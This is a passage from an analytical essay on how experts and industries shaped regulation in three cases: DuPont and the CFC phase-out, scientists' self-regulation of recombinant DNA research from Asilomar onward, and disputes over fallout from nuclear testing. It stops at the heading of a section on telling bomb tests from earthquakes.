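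Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 then lowered the estimate of likely depletion to 2 to 4%. The scientific establishment published these figures itself, although they weakened the case for wider controls, and in this it did the opposite of the tobacco industry. Some EPA staff and environmentalists kept asking for wider controls. Their persistence did not fail Haas's test, which requires advocates to withdraw when findings undermine their causal beliefs. Chlorine was now expected to destroy less ozone, but the new figures did not cast doubt on whether it destroyed any. Continuing to ask for controls was therefore compatible with good faith, though a reasonable advocate should have argued less urgently for a while.

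DuPont responded to the lower estimates by ending its research funding for substitutes. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and no customer would pay more while CFCs remained legal. Richard Heckert, a later chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete". Ending the research made business sense, but it left the company less able to keep its promise if the estimates rose again. A management that took the promise seriously might have kept a small programme going.

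In May 1985 three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported very large losses of ozone over Antarctica each spring. No model had predicted this, so both the high and the low estimates had missed the most serious damage. The models showed a slow global decline and left out the ice clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter and speed up the destruction. Researchers argued for the next two years over whether chlorine or some natural process had caused the hole.

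### DuPont changes its position

The ozone hole brought the issue back into politics before anyone had explained what caused the hole. In June 1986 two DuPont experts, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reassessed the science. American limits on aerosols had held production down for years, but refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up the difference, and the companies expected growth to continue. Steed and McFarland ran models like those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). They found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and concluded that production should stay at its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and DuPont announced in September that it would support international limits.

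In a position statement that year, DuPont said it had wanted regulators to wait partly because world production had not been growing. It added that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years and that models predicted no significant change for at least several decades. The statement gave a coherent reason for changing position when growth resumed, but it still understated the danger.

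A freeze was also a modest request. EPA officials said at the time that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. That figure implies that for every 100 units of CFCs entering the air each year, natural processes removed about 15. Under a freeze, the atmosphere would keep gaining 85 units a year at first. Halving emissions would reduce the gain to 35, and the 85% cut would reduce it to zero. This rough arithmetic treats production as if it were emission, but it shows how far a freeze fell short of the cut EPA officials described. DuPont also wanted 20 to 30 years for the change to substitutes, while the EPA wanted ten.

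The evidence grew stronger soon after governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Research aircraft flying into the Antarctic hole detected chlorine monoxide, the product of the first step in the cycle above. But on 4 March 1988 Heckert wrote to US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, an expert group whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland and Steed recommended ending nearly all production. Management accepted within a week, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

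Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC division, told the New York Times that his children had called the decision "fantastic" and that "it felt good", as Abbotts (1990) recounts in *Making of the Ozone Hole*. The Greenpeace study also quotes him as seeing "a tremendous market potential", because regulation was about to eliminate 70% of the $3 billion in CFCs sold worldwide. There is no reason to doubt his sincerity on either occasion.

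### Profit, experts or the threat of law

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation gave DuPont an occasion to pursue its economic interests. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than ten years. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two most common CFCs. Few rivals could follow, because the substitutes were hard to make and needed plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Customers would accept the price because the chemical was a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator. But nobody would buy the substitutes while the cheaper CFCs were on sale, so governments had to create the new market.

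Haas gives more credit to experts. He drew on over 35 interviews and on government and United Nations files, and concluded that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials had gathered the evidence, taken it to governments and manufacturers, and helped to write their policies. He thought the network's influence on the American government and on DuPont mattered most, because other countries and companies then had to react. Haas even lists "the capture of various decision-making channels" among the experts' methods. This was not regulatory capture as defined earlier, since the experts did not turn policy away from the public interest. But anyone who thought the science was wrong could have used the same facts to accuse them of it.

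Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone treaty, rejects the popular story that DuPont had a substitute ready and wanted a law that would help sell it. In a reply published in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), Parson wrote that any competent chemist could list the plausible alternatives soon after 1974. The advances that showed they would work came after governments had decided to cut CFCs by half, and companies made those advances because they feared the cuts. On this view, DuPont had no decisive lead and was responding to science and the approach of regulation.

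Roger Pielke, whose categories of expert the first section described, thought this overstated. Dialogue Earth sets out the opposing case, that technology made political action easier. DuPont identified a chemical called HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. The disagreement is partly about what counts as having a substitute. After patenting a process, a company still has to build a factory and show that the product is safe for people and won't damage compressors.

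DuPont's change of position in 1986 cannot decide between these accounts. A company that had come to believe the science would have backed a freeze, and so would one that had seen a profit in it, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Other evidence is more informative:

- **Timing.** CFCs had earned poor returns since the late 1970s and the basic list of substitutes had barely changed, so profit alone does not explain why DuPont moved in 1986. Its forecasts of growth, the hole and the prospect of an American law were all new. Steed and the head of the Alliance believed that strict domestic regulation was coming unless industry acted.
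- **Research records.** DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and restarted the work only in 1986, according to Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its spending then passed $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. This looks more like a company in a hurry than one with a finished product. Patents on substitutes also more than doubled after the treaty compared with a statistical estimate of the trend without it. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, one would expect a single burst of filings once the treaty was public.
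- **Rivals.** European producers could read the same journals but faced weaker domestic pressure, and France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. That counts against the idea that science was enough by itself. European companies suspected DuPont of a secret breakthrough, yet by 1989 they were expecting the British firm ICI to open its first HFC-134a plant only months after DuPont's.
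- **Conflicts between science and profit.** In 1988 scientists warned that HCFC-22, a substitute that still contained some chlorine, might soon prove unacceptable. DuPont and others expanded production of such chemicals anyway, and DuPont lobbied Congress in 1990 against early limits on them.

The HCFC episode is the closest thing to a clean test of DuPont's good faith, and the company did not do well. But it had a respectable argument that customers without HCFCs would keep using the far more harmful CFCs, and by 1991 it had accepted limits on the worst HCFCs.

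Parson seems right about the order of events, and Maxwell and Briscoe seem right about why DuPont could accept them so calmly. Their accounts differ less than they appear to, because Maxwell and Briscoe include the threat of regulation in their explanation. DuPont's internal profit forecasts from before September 1986 would settle more of the question. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on DuPont officials who volunteered their time, and no court has forced the company to open its files, as the tobacco companies had to open theirs.

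### A treaty with scheduled reviews

The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century. By the arithmetic above, chlorine would have kept accumulating even with full compliance. The treaty did not control HCFCs. Consumption was also growing fast in developing countries, which saw no reason to pay for a problem others had caused. If the negotiators had stopped there, historians would probably remember the treaty as a half-measure.

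But the treaty provided for regular scientific review. A Scientific Assessment Panel reports to the member governments every three or four years, and its chairs bring new problems to the governments' meetings, according to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026). Hundreds of scientists contribute to the reports. For the 2026 edition, authors wrote two rounds of drafts and sent the second to outside reviewers. They could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June, according to NOAA, the American atmospheric agency.

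This arrangement dealt with the problem DuPont had raised in the 1970s, when it asked governments to do nothing until the science was clearer. Under the treaty, governments acted on what they knew and set a date to review the evidence. Opponents could not use uncertainty to delay limits indefinitely, and supporters had to return to the evidence if they wanted to keep a limit permanently.

The treaty's limits got tighter. In June 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. In 1991 DuPont, which now had substitutes to sell, encouraged the EPA to go faster, and President Bush later brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. A 2016 amendment, signed in Kigali, extended the treaty to HFCs, the chlorine-free substitutes, because they are powerful greenhouse gases. The International Ozone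 Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

Falkner thinks companies shaped this tightening as much as scientists did. Governments never seriously considered running their own programmes to find substitutes, so they relied on the chemical industry to tell them how fast a phase-out could go. Such dependence can lead to information capture. Governments' positions on HCFCs followed the producers' plans. DuPont invested in HCFCs as well as HFCs, and the American government resisted early limits on HCFCs. ICI moved more decisively to HFCs, and most European governments pressed for faster limits.

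The chemical companies did not control all the knowledge, and this protected the negotiators. Electronics manufacturers had used a CFC to clean circuit boards. Rather than wait for DuPont's replacement, they switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

### The ozone layer in 2026

The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000,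 relative to levels before the hole appeared. The 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer is recovering. In its September bulletin, WMO (2026) describes the 2025 hole as one of the smallest in decades, with a maximum deficit of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, and notes that ozone concentrations stayed above those of the worst years in the early 2000s. Like the tobacco companies, a lobbyist could mislead a legislator by citing an accurate figure from either year without context.

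Simulations of a world without the treaty's controls suggest that emissions could have destroyed up to two thirds of the ozone layer by 2065, with a risk of millions of additional cancer cases. These figures depend on how long governments would have let production grow after people began to notice the damage, so they are better treated as an upper range than as a forecast.

The phase-out does not cover ozone-depleting substances that chemical plants use as raw materials. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6% of the amount produced for this use leaks out, compared with 0.5% in their reference case, and that continued leaks could delay ozone recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. Governments have also found that the amount of HFC-23, another greenhouse gas, in the air does not match what countries report. Only independent measurements can expose such a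 mismatch. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. At their November 2026 meeting, governments acknowledged the importance of new monitoring stations but could not agree on how to run them.

### Judging the scientists

**Was the claim accurate?** Molina and Rowland were right about how CFCs destroy ozone. Estimates of how much ozone would be lost were unreliable for over a decade, and the lower figures of the early 1980s would have misled a government most. An official in 1978 had good grounds for limiting CFCs in spray cans, where the alternatives were obvious, but weaker grounds for banning every use.

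On the whole, the scientists who warned about ozone loss treated evidence and interests well. They published estimates that hurt the case for regulation and argued openly over the cause of the hole. They also had something to gain, including research money and reputation, and Molina and Rowland later shared a Nobel Prize. Michael McElroy, a Harvard chemist, gave a good example of open advocacy when he testified to Congress in October 1987. He said there was no longer reason to doubt the role of industrial chlorine, and then said that "in my opinion" governments should make further cuts at once. Because he marked the advice as his opinion, a listener could accept the finding without accepting the advice.

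Some of their allies were less careful. In 1986 David Doniger, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warned of an emergency that would make the Chernobyl nuclear disaster look like "a trash fire at the county dump". Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole at the time.

The experts' work almost certainly made the policy better. Without the 1974 paper, nobody would have had a reason to limit CFCs, and without later measurements, governments might have stopped at a 50% cut. It is harder to say how much the experts' lobbying added to the effect of their findings. Haas's interviews show that they had access and were persuasive, but the ozone hole would have frightened the public anyway.

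### Judging DuPont

**Was the claim accurate?** DuPont was right in the 1970s that the theory was unproven. Its 1986 statement that models predicted no significant change in ozone for decades was out of date within two years, and Heckert's March 1988 letter was out of date within two weeks. Its warnings about cost were also too pessimistic, because the more expensive substitutes added little to the price of most products.

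DuPont handled evidence and interests better than the tobacco companies did, but worse than the scientists. It paid for outside research, helped set up a reliable system for reporting CFC production, employed atmospheric scientists and eventually acted on what they told it. It kept its 1975 promise, although later than it should have. But its emphasis tended to follow its commercial position. It stressed uncertainty while it depended on CFCs, then stressed the dangers of delay once it had substitutes to sell. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the phase-out's financial effects in the week of the decision. That may be literally true, but managers had been weighing those effects since 1986.

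Whether DuPont's lobbying led to better policy depends on the period. In the 1970s and early 1980s it probably helped to delay wider controls, though low estimates of ozone loss and an unsympathetic administration would have delayed them anyway. Later modelling suggests that early action with mid-1970s technology would have made the ozone hole smaller and the recovery faster. From 1986, DuPont's support for controls broke up the industry's opposition and made a treaty easier to reach. DuPont preferred that treaty to a stricter American law, but an American law could not have bound producers in Europe or Asia.

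The treaty did not restrict HCFCs at first, and this is the best candidate for capture. It suited the large producers, and they lobbied to keep it that way. Even if it meets the standard of intent, which nobody has shown, it was weak capture at most, because the public was far better off with the treaty than without one. Governments also took back some of what the producers had gained. From the start of 1990, a tax that Congress had passed in 1989 took some of the windfall profit on CFCs. A separate law later in 1990 limited HCFCs and included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, then the most widely used substitute.

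## Recombinant DNA: scientists who wrote the rules for their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that the technique could create new diseases, so they paused part of their own research, drafted safety rules and asked the American government to oversee the work. Three years later many of the same people lobbied Congress against a law to regulate it. Because biologists were both the experts and the people facing regulation, the case is useful for learning to tell an honest change of mind from a merely convenient one.

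### Splicing genes

Restriction enzymes are proteins that cut DNA at particular points. One, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that join to any DNA cut by the same enzyme. Researchers can use EcoRI to splice toad DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass to one another. A bacterium that takes up the altered plasmid copies the toad DNA as it multiplies. Biologists call the spliced molecule recombinant DNA.

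The usual host was Escherichia coli (E. coli), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, described a plan to give E. coli genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. Robert Pollack, who was teaching Mertz on a summer course, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment after consulting colleagues.

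Concern spread in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy gave the job to Berg. A year later, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The combined DNA might then spread through bacteria in people and cause cancer.

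The eleven signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile research. Much of that research was their own, since Berg, Boyer and Cohen signed. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

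### Four days at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. The fullest account comes from Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director that year and so had a stake in how people remembered the meeting. According to his *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg made the final choice of guests. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the meeting ended.

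The scientists already knew about physical containment, which uses airlocks, ventilation and careful technique to keep organisms inside a laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, pressed them to add biological containment, which means crippling the organism so that it cannot survive outside. The two kinds of protection multiply, so if an accident releases a million bacteria and only one in 100 million can survive outside, the chance that any survive is about 1%.

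Few of the people writing the rules knew much about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked one panel how many of its members had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they sheepishly admitted to very little experience. Some reassuring evidence was also available before the rules were written. Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for the conference participants to absorb this.

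On the last morning the organisers handed out a statement they had written overnight. It allowed most work to resume under safeguards matched to the estimated danger, and deferred some experiments. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, who objected to endorsing wording he had not seen, and James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure. Both had signed the 1974 letter. Watson had already called for an end to the pause without the restrictions one panel proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, had immediately asked what had changed in six months.

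### Guidelines, and a city that wanted a say

NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the Asilomar conference ended and adopted its statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Full guidelines followed in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratories for harmless organisms to sealed ones with airlocks and protective clothing. The riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose NIH funding, but breaking them was not a crime.

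The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, should not also regulate it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. His objection was sound in principle, but its funding also gave NIH unusual power to make scientists comply.

The public dispute began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory at the third containment level. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called hearings in 1976 and warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend work at that level while a board of eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the city council overrode Vellucci and allowed the research under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, as Time's *Doomsday* reported.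 These rules were the first American law on recombinant DNA research. The episode is evidence against the biologists' fear that laypeople would panic, since the eight citizens spent some months on the matter and came close to agreeing with NIH.

### The 1977 campaign against legislation

Other towns took up the issue, and members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. Many researchers at first wanted a federal law because it would replace differing local rules with one standard for universities and industry. They were still urging Congress to pass one in the spring of 1977, according to Fields in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, but by August they were fighting the leading proposal.

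That bill, mainly the work of Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created an 11-member commission to license and inspect laboratories. Six members had to be people who had never worked professionally in biological research, and the other five would be specialists with no financial interest in recombinant DNA. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, helped to organise more than two dozen scientific groups against it. They objected to the power laypeople would hold and to what they saw as an unnecessary bureaucracy, whose first-year cost the Senate's own report put at $3.6 million. They were willing to accept a milder House bill that left authority with NIH's parent department and gave researchers substantial representation on local safety committees.

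The scientists also said the danger had turned out to be small. At two summer conferences, 277 of them signed protests, one of which stated that "no indication of actual danger has been uncovered". Some opponents compared the legislation to the Soviet Union's destruction of its own genetics under Trofim Lysenko. In *Legislating the Laboratories*, a New York Times article from that summer, Sullivan rejected the comparison because Congress wanted to decide what was safe, whereas Soviet officials had decreed what was true.

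On 14 July Sherwood Gorbach, of Tufts University's medical school, gave NIH the most influential new evidence. He reported that about 50 experts had met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Tests on human volunteers supported the view that such bacteria could not establish themselves outside the laboratory.

Congress never passed a law regulating recombinant DNA research. NIH eased its requirements for E. coli from January 1979 and loosened the rest quickly in the early 1980s. By about 1982 only a few duties remained, and local institutions carried them out.

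### Honest and convenient revision

The biologists may have acted in good faith, being cautious while they knew little and relaxing as they learned more. But scientists who simply wanted to be left alone would also have announced that the evidence had improved. The biologists' motives are easier to judge from who did the new studies, whether critics could examine them, and whether the conclusion came before the evidence.

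The Falmouth workshop included the kind of specialist Anderson had found missing at Asilomar. Researchers from Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service took part, and their field, infectious disease, had little to gain from gene splicing. The sponsors were less independent, because two units of NIH paid for the meeting while NIH's director was trying to keep the research under guidelines instead of a statute.

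Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, is probably the best example of a scientist who changed his view in good faith. In 1974 he stopped some of his own experiments and sent out a 16-page memorandum arguing for limits that were in some respects tighter than those Berg's group had proposed. He then worked on a version of K-12 too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* described Curtiss telling NIH by April 1977 that the evidence justified looser rules. His change of view is stronger evidence than the same view from Watson, because Curtiss had been one of the most cautious scientists, while Watson had wanted fewer restrictions since Asilomar. Curtiss had a stake in the success of his strain, but he later told NIH's director that disabled strains had survived in people better than expected.

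Critics could check the Falmouth work once the papers appeared in the Journal of Infectious Diseases in May 1978, as *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*. That was ten months after Gorbach's letter. During the congressional debate in those months, Congress had the summary, but most of the data was unpublished. Scientists also argued about later tests, including NIH's own experiments with polyoma, a mouse tumour virus. Some critics thought those results pointed towards a hazard.

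Several prominent biologists took positions before the workshop met. Hogness (1977), who had signed the 1974 letter, argued against federal legislation on 26 January. In April Yanofsky (1977), a Stanford biologist, wrote to NIH's director to complain about restrictions on the lower-risk experiments. They seem to have reached their conclusions before they had the evidence, but Hogness's position was consistent with taking the risk seriously. He favoured the NIH guidelines and opposed a statute, and someone who thinks an activity is dangerous may still prefer rules that an agency can change quickly.

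Claims about safety are easier to criticize. The Falmouth conclusion covered one strain of one bacterium and one kind of harm, so it did not show that other bacteria would be safe hosts or that a laboratory worker could never fall ill. Yet according to Sullivan, some of the people who first raised the alarm now believed the research could be done "in absolute safety".

The clean record was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. By late 1977 biologists could point to more than 250 recombinant DNA investigations without any sign of harm. If each had the same independent probability *p* of causing an accident, the probability of seeing none in 250 would be (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 1.2%. So the record alone could not rule out a risk of one in a hundred per investigation, which would be intolerable if the accident were an epidemic. The argument for relaxing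 the rules had to rest on what scientists had learned about *E. coli* K-12.

For most of these scientists the revision seems to have been honest about K-12, with some convenient stretching when they explained it to Congress.

### Did the scientists want to keep outsiders away?

The historian Susan Wright gives a less flattering account in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argues that Asilomar treated the issue as a technical one from the start, and that once everyone accepted this, biologists seemed the natural people to settle it. The science remained uncertain throughout, so in her view the facts alone could not have determined either the strict rules or their removal. She argues that interests, including those of a young biotechnology industry, helped decide the outcome.

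The conference gives this view a good deal of support. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that biologists should not regulate the technology alone. Organisers handed out copies but held no formal discussion of it. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits and government agencies the scientists might face, and Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to close ranks.

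Biological weapons were also off the agenda. The organisers said a 1972 treaty already covered them, but they also feared an alarmist reaction, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). Cobb writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The meeting, which focused on accidents, therefore did not discuss the weapons work of some of its own participants.

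Still, if scientists had wanted to keep outsiders away in 1974, they would have done better to keep quiet. They published their fears in a leading journal, invited reporters and lawyers, and asked a government agency to take over. The charge of excluding outsiders fits 1977 much better, when Halvorson's coalition said openly that the Senate bill gave laypeople too much authority. Wright's argument about framing is stronger than an accusation of intent because it doesn't require anyone to have planned what followed.

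Britain provides a rough comparison. Its advisory group included trade unionists representing laboratory workers, who would have been the first to fall ill. British and American policies differed between 1976 and 1978, then became similar again. Wright attributes the renewed similarity to worries about international competition and pressure to deregulate. We would also expect it if the evidence had persuaded outsiders, so the comparison does little to show which explanation is right.

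Most reassessments for the fiftieth anniversary agree with the critics on participation. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) describes scientific self-regulation as Asilomar's real legacy, and argues that it may win public acquiescence for a while but causes "reactive distrust" in the long run. Michael Imperiale, a virologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that in 1975 a tiny number of people did this work and could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and Imperiale has come to think that researchers should not decide alone.

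Wider participation can make agreement harder, though. In February 2025 about 300 people, including social scientists, activists and artists, met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. They produced 27 separate statements, each of which needed the support of only a tenth of those present. The 1975 meeting had produced a single set of rules, largely because Berg had limited both who was invited and what they discussed.

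### Was it a false alarm?

Watson came to think the whole affair was a mistake. In 1977 he complained that talk of monsters and super bugs had turned the debate into "a surrealistic nightmare". The rules also hindered the experiments that would have measured the risk, because the most worrying DNA combinations could be studied only in high-security laboratories, which were scarce.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, estimated in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee delayed the field by two or three years at most. Walters had helped to run the process he was judging, but he also identified its main fault. The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revising them, unlike the later ozone treaty with its scheduled reviews, so proposals to relax a rule could look like attempts to break it. The 1979 revision added a procedure.

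Whether the alarm was unreasonable depends on what people knew when they raised it. Suppose a two-year delay reduces society's welfare by 1 unit and a laboratory-made epidemic would reduce it by 10,000. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the epidemic by more than 1 in 10,000. Nobody in 1974 could have shown that the chance was smaller than that. If the evidence of 1977 had lowered it to one in a million, someone with the same values should have wanted the rules loosened. People can overestimate a risk in good faith and still have sound judgement, provided they revise their estimate when the evidence changes.

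### Accuracy, conduct and policy

The specific fear appears to have been wrong. Recombinant DNA research produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident in the three decades after 1975. But Berg's group had claimed only that the hazard was possible and unmeasured, which was accurate. The strongest criticism of their judgement is that they consulted too few infectious disease specialists, who might have reassured them sooner.

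The scientists treated evidence well in 1974 and somewhat less well in 1977, but they handled conflicts of interest worse. In November 1974, during the pause and three months before Asilomar, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques, which Cohen and Boyer eventually secured. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg already knew of this effort by the time of the meeting. Cobb says Berg was horrified to learn of it. The scientists at Asilomar never debated the patent, and Cobb thinks publicity would have made self-regulation look like a way of getting rich. The participants deserved to know about it, even though there is no sign that it shaped the rules and Cohen voted against them.

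Commercial interests grew quickly after that. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Their breach counts against the claim, made to Congress, that scientists could police themselves. But NIH could punish offenders. When Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised genetic treatment on two patients in 1980, NIH penalised him through his current grants and his access to new ones.

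The policy was probably better than having no rule. It allowed time to study K-12 without too great a burden, and it gave frightened towns a standard to adopt. It may also have been better than Kennedy's commission, because NIH could relax guidelines more easily than Congress could amend a statute. The policy was weakest on industry, which a law could have covered. The National Library of Medicine says federal agencies compelled the few private laboratories to comply, but Time described industry laboratories as unregulated in 1977, and Walters recalls companies submitting proposals voluntarily.

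None of this meets the definition of regulatory capture. The scientists steered regulation towards a form that suited them, but nobody has shown that they repeatedly turned it away from the public interest, and the coalition's principles allowed for some legislation. The hardest episode to defend came in 1980 and 1981, when some of Asilomar's organisers supported proposals to abolish the NIH committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. By then the evidence on K-12 was good, but researchers were moving on to other organisms and to human patients. Fredrickson and the committee's chairman, a former congressman, relaxed the rules further but kept the committee.

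## Nuclear test bans: experts on both sides of a treaty

American scientists argued for more than thirty years over whether their country should stop testing nuclear weapons. Very few of them stood to make money from the answer, but they had other interests of the kind that can influence expert advice. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore stood to lose a large part of their work under a ban. Their opponents had reputations and a cause to protect, and the seismologists among them also had research budgets.

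### Fallout

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo contaminated a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive debris, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Debris from other tests drifted round the world and gave everybody a much smaller dose. Linus Pauling, an American chemist who won a Nobel Prize that year, argued that these small doses would kill people too. In 1957 his appeal for an end to testing drew over 2,000 favourable replies from scientists within ten days. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition, listed in the Oregon State University archives as from himself and "9234 Other Scientists".

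President Eisenhower complained of "scientists that seem to be out of their own field of competence", according to the National Library of Medicine. He had a point, since most of the signatories had probably never studied what radiation does to people. But the same objection applied to Edward Teller, the nuclear physicist who did most to reassure the public.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed nuclear bombs and also advised the public on the dangers of testing them. In 1955 it published a report on fallout that many people criticised as a biased defence of testing (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). Willard Libby, a chemist on the Commission, dismissed the radioactive carbon-14 from tests as insignificant compared with the amount that occurs naturally (*Nuclear Fallout*, Earth Magazine).

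Yet the two sides' estimates were close. Pauling (1959) reported that AEC scientists expected carbon-14 from the tests done by then to harm about a million people, counting birth defects, stillbirths and early deaths, while he estimated about two million. Carbon-14 takes more than 5,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, so the harm would be spread over many generations.

The experts disagreed mainly over how to express the risk. Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009) quotes Pauling as saying in 1958 that each year of testing would probably kill about 15,000 people then living, through leukaemia, bone cancer and other diseases. With just under three billion people in the world, that was about a one in 200,000 chance of death for each person. Teller could accept that figure and still say that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. Nobody could check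 the figure directly, because 15,000 extra deaths would not be detectable among the tens of millions of deaths each year. Pauling assumed that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose, and his opponents could reply that very small doses might do no harm.

Later research supports Pauling more on cancer than on heredity. The average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about a twentieth of what people receive each year from natural sources, so the typical person did have little to fear. But some children received far more, because cows that eat contaminated grass pass iodine-131 into their milk, and it collects in children's thyroids. Estimates based on a 1997 National Cancer Institute study put the extra American thyroid cancers from the Nevada tests at between 11,000 and 212,000, though most people survive the disease. However, researchers who followed the children of Hiroshima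 and Nagasaki survivors found no clear rise in inherited defects, and most of the harm in Pauling's largest estimates was to future children.

Pauling presented those totals without caution. In a letter to President Kennedy, he wrote that repeating the Soviet tests of 1961 would seriously damage over 20 million unborn children, and asked whether Kennedy would be guilty of "this monstrous immorality" (Atomic Insights, *Linus Pauling Letter to President Kennedy about nuclear weapons testing*).

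More usefully, a citizens' group in St Louis measured exposure. Strontium-90, another product of nuclear explosions, behaves like calcium, so growing children store it in their bones and teeth. The group's volunteers collected tens of thousands of baby teeth a year, and a university laboratory, funded by the federal Public Health Service, began analysing them in 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

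Senators could not have seen that figure in 1963, because children born that year did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. The figure is often linked to the 1963 treaty because a physician presented the survey's results to the Senate that year, but those results must have shown smaller increases in older children. A fiftyfold rise from almost nothing is also weak evidence of how many children fell ill. Even so, the survey was good advocacy, because its results could have embarrassed the people who ran it and other researchers could repeat it, as some did in Czechoslovakia.

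### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

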